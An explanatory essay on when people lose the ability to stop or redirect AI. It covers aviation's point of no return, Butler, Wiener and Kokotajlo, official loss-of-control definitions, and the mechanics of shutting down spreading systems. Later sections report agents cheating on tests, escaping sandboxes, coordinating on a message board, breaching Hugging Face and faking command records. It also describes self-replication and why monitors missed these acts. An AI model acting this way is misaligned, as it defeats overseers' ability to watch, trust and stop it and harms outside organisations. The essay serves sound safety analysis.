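# The point of no return for human control over the course of AI

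## What does "a point of no return" mean, and how did the phrase reach AI?

An AI point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer redirect or halt the development or use of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers and policy writers use the phrase for different events, from a machine that nobody can switch off to an economy that could not survive without its machines. They disagree about when such a point might come partly because they have different events in mind. The phrase comes from flying, but the worry is older than computers.

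### The aviation term

Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of *point of no return* to 1941, when it meant the point in a flight beyond which an aircraft does not have enough fuel to return to where it started and has to go on. Pilots still know this sense. The figurative sense soon followed, and John P. Marquand used the phrase as the title of a 1949 novel about a New York banker who finds that he cannot go back to the small-town life he left.

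Finding the point takes one line of algebra. Suppose an aircraft has fuel for E hours, covers the ground at speed O on the way out and at speed H on the way home, and turns round after t hours. It flies a distance of O × t outward and H × (E − t) homeward. The two distances must be equal, which gives

t = E × H ÷ (O + H)

For example, suppose an aircraft with 10 hours of fuel flies out at 400 km/h against the wind and home at 600 km/h with the wind. The formula gives 10 × 600 ÷ 1,000, or 6 hours. By then the aircraft is 2,400 km out, and the flight home takes the remaining 4 hours of fuel.

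That flight ends with empty tanks, which no sensible pilot plans for. If the pilot keeps one hour of fuel in reserve, E falls to 9 and the point comes earlier, at 5.4 hours. The aircraft, the wind and the tanks are the same, but the point has moved by 36 minutes because the pilot's idea of an acceptable return has changed.

Aviation authorities build a safety margin into the definition of the point of no return. Brazil's regulator, ANAC, defines it in its glossary entry *PNR* as the furthest point from which an aircraft can get back to base "still retaining a given safety margin of fuel". The margin can be large. Bob Tait's *Aircraft Operation, Performance and Planning* (2015), a study guide for Australian pilots, calculates the point for a charter aircraft that starts with 120 gallons, burns 28 an hour and has a tailwind on the way out. Tait subtracts 3 gallons for taxiing, a fixed reserve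 of 15 gallons and a further allowance of a tenth of the trip fuel. That leaves 199 minutes of flying and puts the point of no return at 86 minutes. A pilot willing to burn the reserves as well would reach it at about 108 minutes. James Albright, a pilot who writes on flight procedures, prefers the name "point of safe return", which makes the safety margin clearer.

The point also moves during the flight. A plan made on the ground cannot allow for changes in fuel consumption after take-off, so the crew has to recalculate the point in the air, as ANAC notes.

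Tait distinguishes the point of no return from the equi-time point, where going on takes exactly as long as going back. If the destination in the first example is 3,000 km away, the equi-time point is 1,800 km out, three hours from either end, and the point of no return (with no reserve) is 2,400 km out. For the 600 km in between, the pilot can still go home, but going on is quicker. That gives the pilot a reason to continue if something goes wrong, though Tait warns that the faster option may not be the safer one. Much of the argument about AI concerns a similar period, when turning back is still possible but carrying on looks easier.

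The comparison with flying has limits. A pilot knows the fuel, the speeds and the way home, and a single crew holds the controls. Nobody has a comparable way to measure human influence over AI, and a decision to turn back would fall to companies and governments that do not trust one another. But the comparison does hold in one respect. An aircraft that passes the point of no return has not crashed. It usually lands where it was meant to, but the pilot can no longer change plans if the weather ahead turns out to be bad.

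### From Butler's letter to Joy's essay

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, described the idea some eighty years before pilots began using the phrase. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life, alongside the animal and vegetable kingdoms. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, a process he likens to natural selection in animals. Butler reasons that because people keep adding to the machines' "self-regulating, self-acting power", the machines must one day become the superior race. He expects them to treat people without cruelty and to keep them in reasonable comfort, as people now keep horses and dogs, because the machines will still need people to feed and repair them and to help build the next generation.

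Parts of the letter are plainly a joke (Butler looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines"), but he ends it by demanding that people destroy every machine at once. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he writes, "this at once proves that the mischief is already done". For Butler, people pass the point of no return as soon as they depend on their machines so much that they can no longer contemplate doing without them.

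Butler's proof has two weaknesses. He concludes both that the machines are "beyond our power to destroy" and that people are "absolutely acquiescent" in their bondage, as though these were the same condition. But people who could destroy a machine and prefer to keep it can still change their minds. He also allows for nothing between total destruction and total servitude, when in practice people keep some control over machines by banning a few, redesigning others and leaving the rest alone. The Press nevertheless called the letter the most notable of his contributions to the paper, in a later article held by the Papers Past archive, and Butler developed its ideas in his novel *Erewhon*.

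Norbert Wiener took up Butler's warning in 1960, by which time machines had begun to learn. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the assumption that because people built a machine, its operation must be "at any time open to human interference and to a change in policy". His evidence was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

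Wiener grants that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but objects that they may understand it too late, just as a driver who brakes on seeing a wall may still hit it. He also compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who can have sound muscles and still be unable to stand because the limbs send back no information about their position. An operator with a working off switch can likewise lack the knowledge to use it: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's point of no return applies to a single machine in operation, and comes when the machine's work can no longer be undone and its operators do not yet understand what is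 happening.

In Wiener's account, the moment depends on people as much as on the machine. It would come later if operators understood more quickly or the machine worked more slowly. Where neither is possible, Wiener advises making quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into the machine is the one people really want. He also saw that a process can be too slow for people to judge. Science develops so slowly compared with a working life that an individual scientist sees only a small stretch of it and can barely judge where it is heading. People may therefore miss the moment in a slow process too. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, notes how closely Wiener's article matches the forum's later discussions of AI risk.

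The best-known statement of the dependence argument is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber". It reached a wide public when Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, quoted it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reported that Joy mainly feared technology that copies itself destructively, whether from genetic engineering, nanotechnology or robotics. Much of the attention went instead to the Kaczynski passage. Kaczynski had killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995, and had got his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), into *The Washington Post* by threatening to kill more.

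In the passage Joy quoted, Kaczynski describes people letting machines make more of their decisions because the machines decide better. This does not require machines to rebel or anyone to plot. In time, running society becomes so complicated that people could not take the decisions back and make them well. The passage's point of no return comes when people can still physically switch the machines off, but "turning them off would amount to suicide".

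*The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019) finds that Kaczynski's wider case against technology rests on very implausible moral premises. Kaczynski counts the harms that technology causes but gives almost no weight to the ones it prevents. He holds, for instance, that "primitive man" can accept disease stoically. Moen nevertheless thinks that several of Kaczynski's worries deserve serious attention. The claim about switching off does not depend on those moral premises, because it concerns what a society can survive, so a reader who values modern medicine can still accept it.

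Fulano, who shared Kaczynski's hostility to technological domination, raised a more awkward objection in *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*: people already depend on machines, which is hard to deny. Dependence on a system does not by itself put it beyond control; people must also have lost the ability to change it piece by piece. A large city would soon be in desperate trouble without electricity or water treatment, yet its people still set rules for power stations, close old ones and build different ones. The quoted argument therefore rests mainly on the step where the decisions become too complicated for people to make. *Bill Joy's Fears* (Kilty, 2000), a sceptical reply to the essay, also contested the premise that people would drift into dependency.

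Moen also sets out an argument from Kaczynski's later book, *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), that competition eliminates groups that restrain their use of a technology, because they tend to lose out to groups that do not. Everyone might prefer to stop, but keep going because whoever stopped first would be at a disadvantage. This argument involves neither fast machines nor dependence.

The idea appeared long before people used the phrase for it. In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed a definition of an AI point of no return.

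### What there would be to stop

Butler was thinking of steam engines and Wiener of machines that played board games. Today the concern is the AI model, a program whose behaviour comes from training instead of rules written by a programmer. During training, computers run the model on an enormous set of examples or tasks, score the results and adjust the numbers inside it a little each time. These numbers, called weights, run to billions or more in a large model and are stored as a computer file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and deleting one copy leaves the others intact.

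Compute usually means chips and the calculations that run on them. Training a leading model takes a vast amount of compute, concentrated in large data centres for weeks or months. Running one copy of the finished model takes far less, though the total is large when serving millions of users. An outsider who wanted to stop AI could therefore find a big training site much more easily than a copied model file.

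An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a company's software, and given a task with many steps. It issues a command, receives the result and chooses the next command, possibly for hours, without a person approving each one. Wiener's problem of speed applies directly to agents. His bottle factory is a simple case of misalignment, a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and the goals its developers or users intended. Misalignment makes it more likely that people will want to stop a system, but a point of no return doesn't require it, since people could also become unable to give up a system that does exactly what they asked.

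"Stopping AI" can mean halting development, so that nobody trains more capable models but existing ones stay in use. It can also mean ending deployment, which means switching off models that people already use. Joy's essay contains both ideas. The passage about suicide concerns machines already in use, but Joy later urged scientists to refuse work on technologies that might cause harm, which would prevent those technologies from being built.

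Halting development and withdrawing a deployed system hurt different people. A halt first hurts developers and their investors, while everyone else misses out on future benefits. Withdrawal takes away something a hospital or bank may already rely on. A society can also lose one option and keep the other. Once thousands of people have the weights of a capable model, no government can expect to withdraw it, but a government may still be able to forbid the training of a larger one. A company may be able to withdraw its own product within hours but have no way to stop a rival from training the next one.

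Discussions of the point of no return describe three versions, which differ in what people have lost. The technical point passes when people can no longer stop AI, either because the systems can prevent it or because the weights and chips have spread beyond their reach. The economic point passes when people could still stop AI, but society depends on it too much to accept the losses from giving it up. The political point passes when people could stop AI and society could accept the losses, but nobody with the power to stop it can reach the decision to do so.

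## How can the point be defined precisely?

The technical, economic and political versions describe what people would lose, but not how to tell when they had lost it. Kokotajlo proposed a test in 2020 in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. People often brought up forecasts of an AI takeover when discussing their careers, because a plan that takes ten years to produce results is little use if AI takes over in five. Kokotajlo argued that the date to plan around is "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", which might come years before any AI holds political power.

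Kokotajlo gives three examples, and no AI governs anyone yet in any of them. In one, a developer has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and still keeps it confined. Nobody knows how to align it with human intentions. Other developers will soon finish and release their own AGIs, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The only defence against their unaligned systems is another unaligned system. An AI conquest might take years, but the people who wanted to prevent it run out of options before it starts.

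Another example needs only weak, specialised systems that have spread through the economy and whose abilities are improving much faster than the methods for making them safe. They earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow development or to keep AI out of positions of power. In the remaining example, AI is good at little except persuasion. Factions with better persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take a warning seriously, or the people who would have given the warning have fallen out with each other or become worse at seeking the truth. In either case, the point of no return comes before anyone has built the AI that the warning was about.

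Kokotajlo credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same idea. In discussing existential risks, such as human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation, Ord mentioned climate change as a case where the effects come long after the cause. He advised people to focus on "the time of action", when they can still make a difference, rather than the time of the disaster.

The post defines the point in two ways, which can give different dates. It first defines the point as when the group can no longer significantly reduce the risk, and later as when the group has "significantly less influence over the course of the future than we used to". A group that starts with excellent prospects could lose half of them and still be able to reduce the risk significantly, so it would reach the second point well before the first. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may fade over several years and may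 have begun to do so already.

Gabriel Alfour, who writes about AI risk, distinguishes two points of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to stop humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people have AI systems that they will not want to turn off, for instance because the systems are too entangled with the economy, the armed forces, geopolitics or romantic relationships. Alfour expects the soft point to come first and thinks it would be about as difficult to recover from as the hard one.

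Alfour asks whether humanity can turn AI off, while Kokotajlo asks whether a small group can reduce the risk by any means, including safety research and political persuasion. If that group broke up tomorrow, it would pass Kokotajlo's point, but humanity might still be far from both of Alfour's.

### Official definitions of loss of control

The nearest term in official documents is "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines it in two ways. The summary describes AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The chapter on the subject describes cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

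The two definitions do not always apply to the same cases. Suppose engineers know they could stop a runaway system by cutting the power to a whole country for a month. The summary's definition does not apply, because they have a clear path to regaining control, but the chapter's does, because that path is extremely costly. In the opposite case, an easy remedy exists but nobody has discovered it. Then only the summary's definition applies, because "no clear path" depends partly on what people know, while "costly or impossible" depends on what a remedy would take.

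*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) uses almost the same words as the summary, but refers to systems outside "human control" instead of "anyone's control". It covers both active loss, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to control them, and passive loss, in which people cede control. Its examples include people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, and AI slowly gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence. The chapter in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only active loss, and a separate discussion of human autonomy covers part of the problem of over-reliance. The chapter's definition therefore fits Alfour's hard point much better than the soft one.

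Under the European Union's definition, a loss of control can be temporary. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models who sign it. It describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code covers reversibility separately, in a list of six characteristics that contribute to making a risk "systemic". One of the six is that the harm would be permanent or would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to reverse.

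Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research illustrate the difference with two kinds of incident. In one, a model cheats to get a high score on a test. In the other, a coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. Both arguably count as loss of control under the European wording, because the users could not reliably direct the system, but neither counts under the "no clear path" wording, because people easily regained control.

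Stix and colleagues also quote a bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Its list of loss-of-control scenarios includes a system that breaks its operators' rules or works outside its intended scope, whether or not control can be regained. A *Q&A* (2026) by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, describes loss of control as a model diverging so far from its authorised constraints that a human operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes".

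| Definition | Who has lost control | Must the loss be hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, summary | Everyone | Yes: no clear path back |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chapter | Everyone | Yes: extremely costly or impossible |
| Casper and Mindermann | Humans | Yes: no clear path back |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Humans | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Designers or operators | No |
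| IST | A human operator | Partly: the operator can no longer act, but someone else might |

The middle column matters as much as the last. If a thief copies a model's weights and runs the model on rented chips, the developer has lost control of that copy to the thief and may have no way to get it back. That could be a point of no return for the developer, but it would not be a loss of control in the international report's sense, because someone still controls the system.

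### Degrees of loss, and levels of control

Stix and colleagues concluded that one definition could not cover everything people call loss of control, so they proposed a scale with two axes instead. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence measures how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes, which does not include standing the fallen ones back up.

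The scale has three degrees. *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though containment is still possible with sacrifices. *Strict loss of control* is as severe and permanent as an event can be, as in human extinction. Only strict loss of control is irreversible by definition, but a bounded event might still be a point of no return for an actor who could not make the sacrifices needed to contain it.

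To place real examples on the scale, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion, adapted from a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used for national-level events. Strict loss is at the top of the scale, at about $550 trillion. Bounded loss therefore ranges from a serious cyberattack to a catastrophe nearly 400,000 times as expensive.

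The weakness of the exercise is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence. They reasoned that longer-lasting harm generally costs more, though they acknowledge that the two need not always match. Because each scenario gets the same score on both axes, the graph cannot show a change that is mild but permanent. Alfour's soft point could be such a change, in which a prosperous society has lost the option of giving up its machines. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because its outcome is too uncertain for this method.

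Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most writers on the subject never explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. They see control over a machine as only a means to that end, and give the example of a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook and so goes hungry. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI disrupts something they relied on.

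Chin and colleagues treat control as always relative to who holds it and at what level. A company may have full control of a model while the government, which cannot inspect it, does not control it. A driver who lets a navigation app choose each turn has given up control of the route but keeps control at a higher level by deciding where to go. If the app also chose the destination, the driver would lose this more important kind of control.

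Chin and colleagues list four things that an actor needs in order to be in control:

- the ability to set goals and change them later;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- subsystems whose goals do not conflict with the actor's own.

Wiener's operator has an off switch but does not know when to use it, and so lacks the sensing part of the loop. The ability to change goals is the closest of the four to course-correction, because an actor who can only keep pursuing an old goal cannot turn back.

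Chin and colleagues' definition is very broad. They say that AI far less capable than any superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. Such a loss may be temporary, so the definition of a point of no return must also specify whether the actor can recover.

### The falling ball and the net

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post took the argument about relativity further. The commenter agreed that preventing an outcome requires acting before it happens, but accused Kokotajlo of the "mind projection fallacy", which means mistaking a feature of one's own reasoning for a feature of the world. The commenter argued that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions.

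The reader's example was a 1 kg ball falling to the ground. When does it become too late to stop it? The question has no answer until someone describes the means of stopping it. Suppose the only means is a net that breaks if the ball's momentum exceeds X kg·m/s. A falling ball gains 9.8 m/s of speed every second, so a 1 kg ball that starts from rest has a momentum of 9.8 × t after t seconds. The net can catch it until

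t = X ÷ 9.8

For the same ball and the same fall, a net that can stop a momentum of 19.6 kg·m/s can catch the ball during the first 2 seconds, and one that can stop 49 kg·m/s can catch it during the first 5. If the ball starts 200 metres up, it lands after about 6.4 seconds with a momentum of about 63 kg·m/s, so a net stronger than that can catch it at any time before it lands. Someone without a net can't catch it at any point in the fall.

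Nobody can find the point of no return first and then use it to decide how strong an intervention to prepare, because when that point comes depends on the intervention. The question "What could we do?" therefore comes before "How long do we have?"

In later comments, the reader argued that a historian could date an AI takeover, which would be a physical event, but not the point of no return, which depends on a comparison with what people might have done. The reader doubted that real-world influence would be simple enough to have one identifiable turning point, and complained that Kokotajlo mentioned gradual loss only as an afterthought. In the reader's view, a pessimist should think that most of the opportunity had already gone, a little when OpenAI was founded, a little when Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on the problem, and a little when the ancient Greeks failed to discover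 natural selection.

Kokotajlo agreed with almost all of the original objection. He conceded that the post might have given the impression that the point was an objective fact about the world, but said he had not made that mistake. The post had always referred to a "we", a group or even a single person whose present influence could shrink drastically. He also did not accept that most of the loss must lie in the past, because he meant to measure it from the influence the group has now. Even if the group had far more influence five years ago, the point comes when it has lost most of what it has today.

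The critic is right that the original definition was incomplete, but a quantity that depends on several inputs can still have a correct value once someone supplies them, as X ÷ 9.8 does. Kokotajlo's main claim also still holds. If a net is too weak to catch the ball at the moment it lands, the last chance comes before the landing. Likewise, anyone who could not undo an AI takeover has to act before it happens.

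Measuring from present influence has a different problem. Each time the group checks whether the point has passed, the baseline resets to whatever influence the group has left, so it can never find that the point has passed. To know how much influence it has lost, the group needs a fixed baseline.

### A definition in terms of plans

A usable definition has to name an actor, a limit on cost and a level of success that counts as a real chance. Call the actor A and the highest cost it would accept c. Success means that A stops, slows, reverses or redirects a particular use or line of development of AI after seeing it go wrong. Then let

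V(t) = the best chance of success of any plan open to A at time t, at a cost of at most c

The point of no return is the last time at which V(t) is at least some level θ (the Greek letter theta).

V is an actor's chance of *changing* the course of AI, not the chance that everything turns out well. If it were the chance of a good outcome, a powerless actor who happened to like where AI was heading would have a high V. As defined here, V can fall to zero while AI is still doing exactly what people want.

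Suppose V falls over four years as follows:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

If a real chance means at least an even one, θ is 0.5 and the point of no return is year 2. If A instead regards the point as passed only when it has less than a tenth of today's influence, θ is a tenth of 0.8, or 0.08. V is above that in year 3 and below it in year 4, so the point is year 3. Two people who agree on every number in the table could therefore disagree by a year because they chose different values of θ.

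The table also shows that the point can move later when a group keeps measuring from the present. If A measures again in year 3, a tenth of its influence is only 0.02. V is still 0.05 in year 4, so the point is now beyond the end of the table, although A's prospects are as bad as before.

The right θ depends on the decision. A 5% chance of preventing human extinction may justify a great effort, while a company deciding whether to rely on a supplier would want much better odds of being able to withdraw. The choice of θ matters less where V falls steeply. In the table, for example, every θ above 0.2 and up to 0.5 gives year 2. A tipping process, in which a system shifts quickly once pressure on it passes a threshold, could produce such a fall.

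Raising c adds plans to the list and removes none, so V rises or stays the same, and the point comes later or stays where it was. Similarly, a pilot willing to burn the fuel reserve can turn back later. Alfour's two points also differ in c. At the hard point, V is low however much people are willing to give up, while at the soft point, a plan with a good chance still exists but requires more sacrifice than they will accept.

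The choice of actor is easier to get wrong. A should be a body that can make a decision and carry it out, such as a company, a government or a group of states with a working agreement. Humanity as a whole is a poor choice because nobody can adopt a plan on its behalf, even though people could switch off every data centre tomorrow if they all agreed to do it. Chin and colleagues count a group that cannot come together to choose goals as having lost the ability to set them. In Kokotajlo's example of the confined AGI, the people worried about AI have no plan left, but a government able to close the rival laboratories might still have one.

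"Open to A" should also be limited to plans that A could find and carry out with the knowledge and means it has at the time. Another reader of Kokotajlo's post observed that, in an extreme sense of "could", there is almost no point of no return, because someone could always type the code of a perfectly safe AI. Nobody knows what that code is, so typing it does not count as a plan open to A.

### Why the chance can rise again

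Because V depends on knowledge, it can rise or fall. Another commenter on the post argued that each day leaves less room to steer away from a catastrophe, but that people today are trying to shape events they cannot yet see and will understand the problem better later. Safety research could make an impossible plan workable. V also rises if a frightening accident makes a government willing to accept sacrifices it would have refused the year before.

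The possibility of learning affects V even before anything is learned, since one of the plans open to A is to wait and then choose. Suppose that in year 1 no immediate action has more than a 30% chance of success. A research project will finish within a year. If it succeeds, V will be 0.7, and if it fails, V will be 0.1. The two results are equally likely, so waiting gives A a chance of

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4

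V in year 1 is therefore 0.4, which is below an even chance. If the project succeeds, V rises to 0.7 and A again has a plan worth trying. But A cannot expect V to rise *on average*, because the 0.4 already includes the value of waiting.

With θ at 0.5, anyone who announced in year 1 that the point of no return had passed would have been wrong in half of the possible futures. The definition therefore uses the *last* time that V reaches θ, not the first time it falls below, so that a temporary drop doesn't count as a point of no return.

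A reader raised the same problem with Alfour's soft point. Political will to restrain AI comes and goes, so it could return even if it is absent today. Alfour answered that he had meant a condition in which AI has captured so much that no independent will to govern remains, not just a temporary lack of will.

That answer needs evidence about the future as well as the present. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that failing to recover by some arbitrary date does not prove that a loss is permanent. Anyone who calls a loss irreversible has to explain why the realistic ways to recover would remain unavailable. In the example of the research project, that means explaining why neither a discovery nor a greater willingness to pay could bring V back to 0.5.

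## When could people no longer switch off AI that is already running?

To switch off a running AI system, people have to know that something is wrong, find every running copy, get physical or legal access to the machines, and do all this faster than the system spreads. A company or government passes the technical point of no return when it can no longer do any one of these things. This may happen because the AI resists, as at Alfour's hard point, but also because people notice the problem too late or lose track of the copies.

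### What a shutdown needs

Developers learn what their agents are doing mainly from records, such as logs of the commands an agent ran and the written reasoning that led to them (its "chain of thought"). These records don't help if nobody reads them, if the reader misunderstands them, or if the agent can alter them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear consensus on the best warning signs of a loss of control. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, and people can run openly released models where no developer monitors them.

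Finding every copy of an AI system is easy while all of them run on machines that the developer has listed, but it becomes difficult if the system can copy itself elsewhere. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model can't normally read its own weights, so it can't copy itself the way a program copies a file. But an agent with access to the file system where its weights are stored could copy them and start a new instance. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from Palisade Research, demonstrated this with three models whose weights are public. Each model broke into a vulnerable server and installed its weights and the software needed to run them, and the new copy then did the same to another server. The longest chain covered three hops from one machine to another. Because the targets were vulnerable, the experiment doesn't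 show how far a system would get against well-defended networks, but it does mean that disconnecting the original machine may not be enough.

Who can switch off a running AI depends on who owns the machines. A developer can shut down its own servers, but to stop a copy on someone else's computer it needs the owner's help or a court order, and a court has no power over a server abroad.

The time available depends on how fast the system spreads. Suppose a system starts as one copy and doubles every day, and responders can find and disable 1,000 copies a day. If there are N copies today, tomorrow there will be

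2 × N − 1,000

Once responders start shutting down copies, the number shrinks if it is below 1,000 and grows if it is above. Left alone, the system reaches 512 copies on day 9 and 1,024 on day 10. Responders who start on day 9 have 24 copies left the next day and shut those down the day after. Responders who start on day 10 never catch up. Doubling the team's capacity from 1,000 to 2,000 copies a day extends the deadline by only one day, the same gain as noticing the problem a day sooner. Fixing the security flaw that lets the system spread would help far more because it would stop the doubling. If the flaw stays open, a single missed copy is enough to restart the spread.

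A company turning off its own service can meet these requirements most easily, since it knows where its servers are and needs nobody's permission. A state turning off the data centres on its territory can use the law or cut the electricity, and does not have to know which machine holds a copy of the system. But it also cuts off everyone else who uses those data centres, and its authority stops at the border. Stopping a system that has copied itself across many countries requires every government with a copy on its territory to act at about the same time. If one country refuses or never finds its copy, the system can spread again from there. Anyone can also restart the system if its weights are public.

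### Agents that left their test environments

Two disclosures in July 2026 showed what can happen when a single company shuts down its AI. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were taking a test of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and were looking for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarised an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

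OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the affected service, unintentionally wiping the board. The leaders of that response did not know about the board or why it mattered, and the agents had a new one by 8 July. Within days, the agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the activity, stopped it on its own systems, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI began investigating only after an internal alert on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting.

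Once OpenAI understood the problem, it had the access it needed to respond. It stopped the test runs, deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and paused some of its training. It could have learned of the problem sooner with a tool it already had. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had covered these tests.

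OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and entered the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and identified the incidents the next day. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

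OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access, so they mostly treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic found no case in which a model copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. Its newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but an older one carried on despite recognising this. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

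OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is quick for people, but in July more than 50 agents had posted on the new message board within a few hours of its first message. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. This would remove the human delay, but the decision would depend on records that agents may be able to alter. Greenblatt reports that in more than 7% of the transcripts an agent had made the record show a false result for a command. Those were small, easily noticed trials, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in editing the original transcripts afterwards. But they looked at little outside the week of 7 to 13 July, and the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, not people.

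The European Commission has responded at the pace of a legal process. Its AI Office, which gained powers to enforce the European Union's AI Act in August, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, quotes the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission itself said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

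The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. An investigation that opens five months after an incident cannot stop an agent, but it could push companies to monitor their tests better. If the exemption applies, the law will be weakest for tests in which companies deliberately remove safeguards.

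### Stopping a system that has spread around the world

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread, or soon would, across the world's computers and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the continuity of the US government. He considers three responses that might work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone at short notice.

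The most drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, causing sudden high voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and possibly destroy the small components connected to it. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field to a tenth of that. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would receive more than three-quarters of the peak strength. Covering the contiguous United States at that level would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and it is not known how long that would take.

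For the pulse to be worth using, Vermeer argues, four things would have to be true:

- it would damage or disrupt enough of the electronics on which the AI depends, which nobody can establish without setting one off;
- the United States would have enough suitable warheads and the means to deliver them;
- the pulse would harm the AI's plans more than it harmed people's ability to survive and keep fighting;
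- other nuclear powers would not mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially if the pulse had to cover the whole world. If the United States knew which sites to target, it would probably do better to cut their power.

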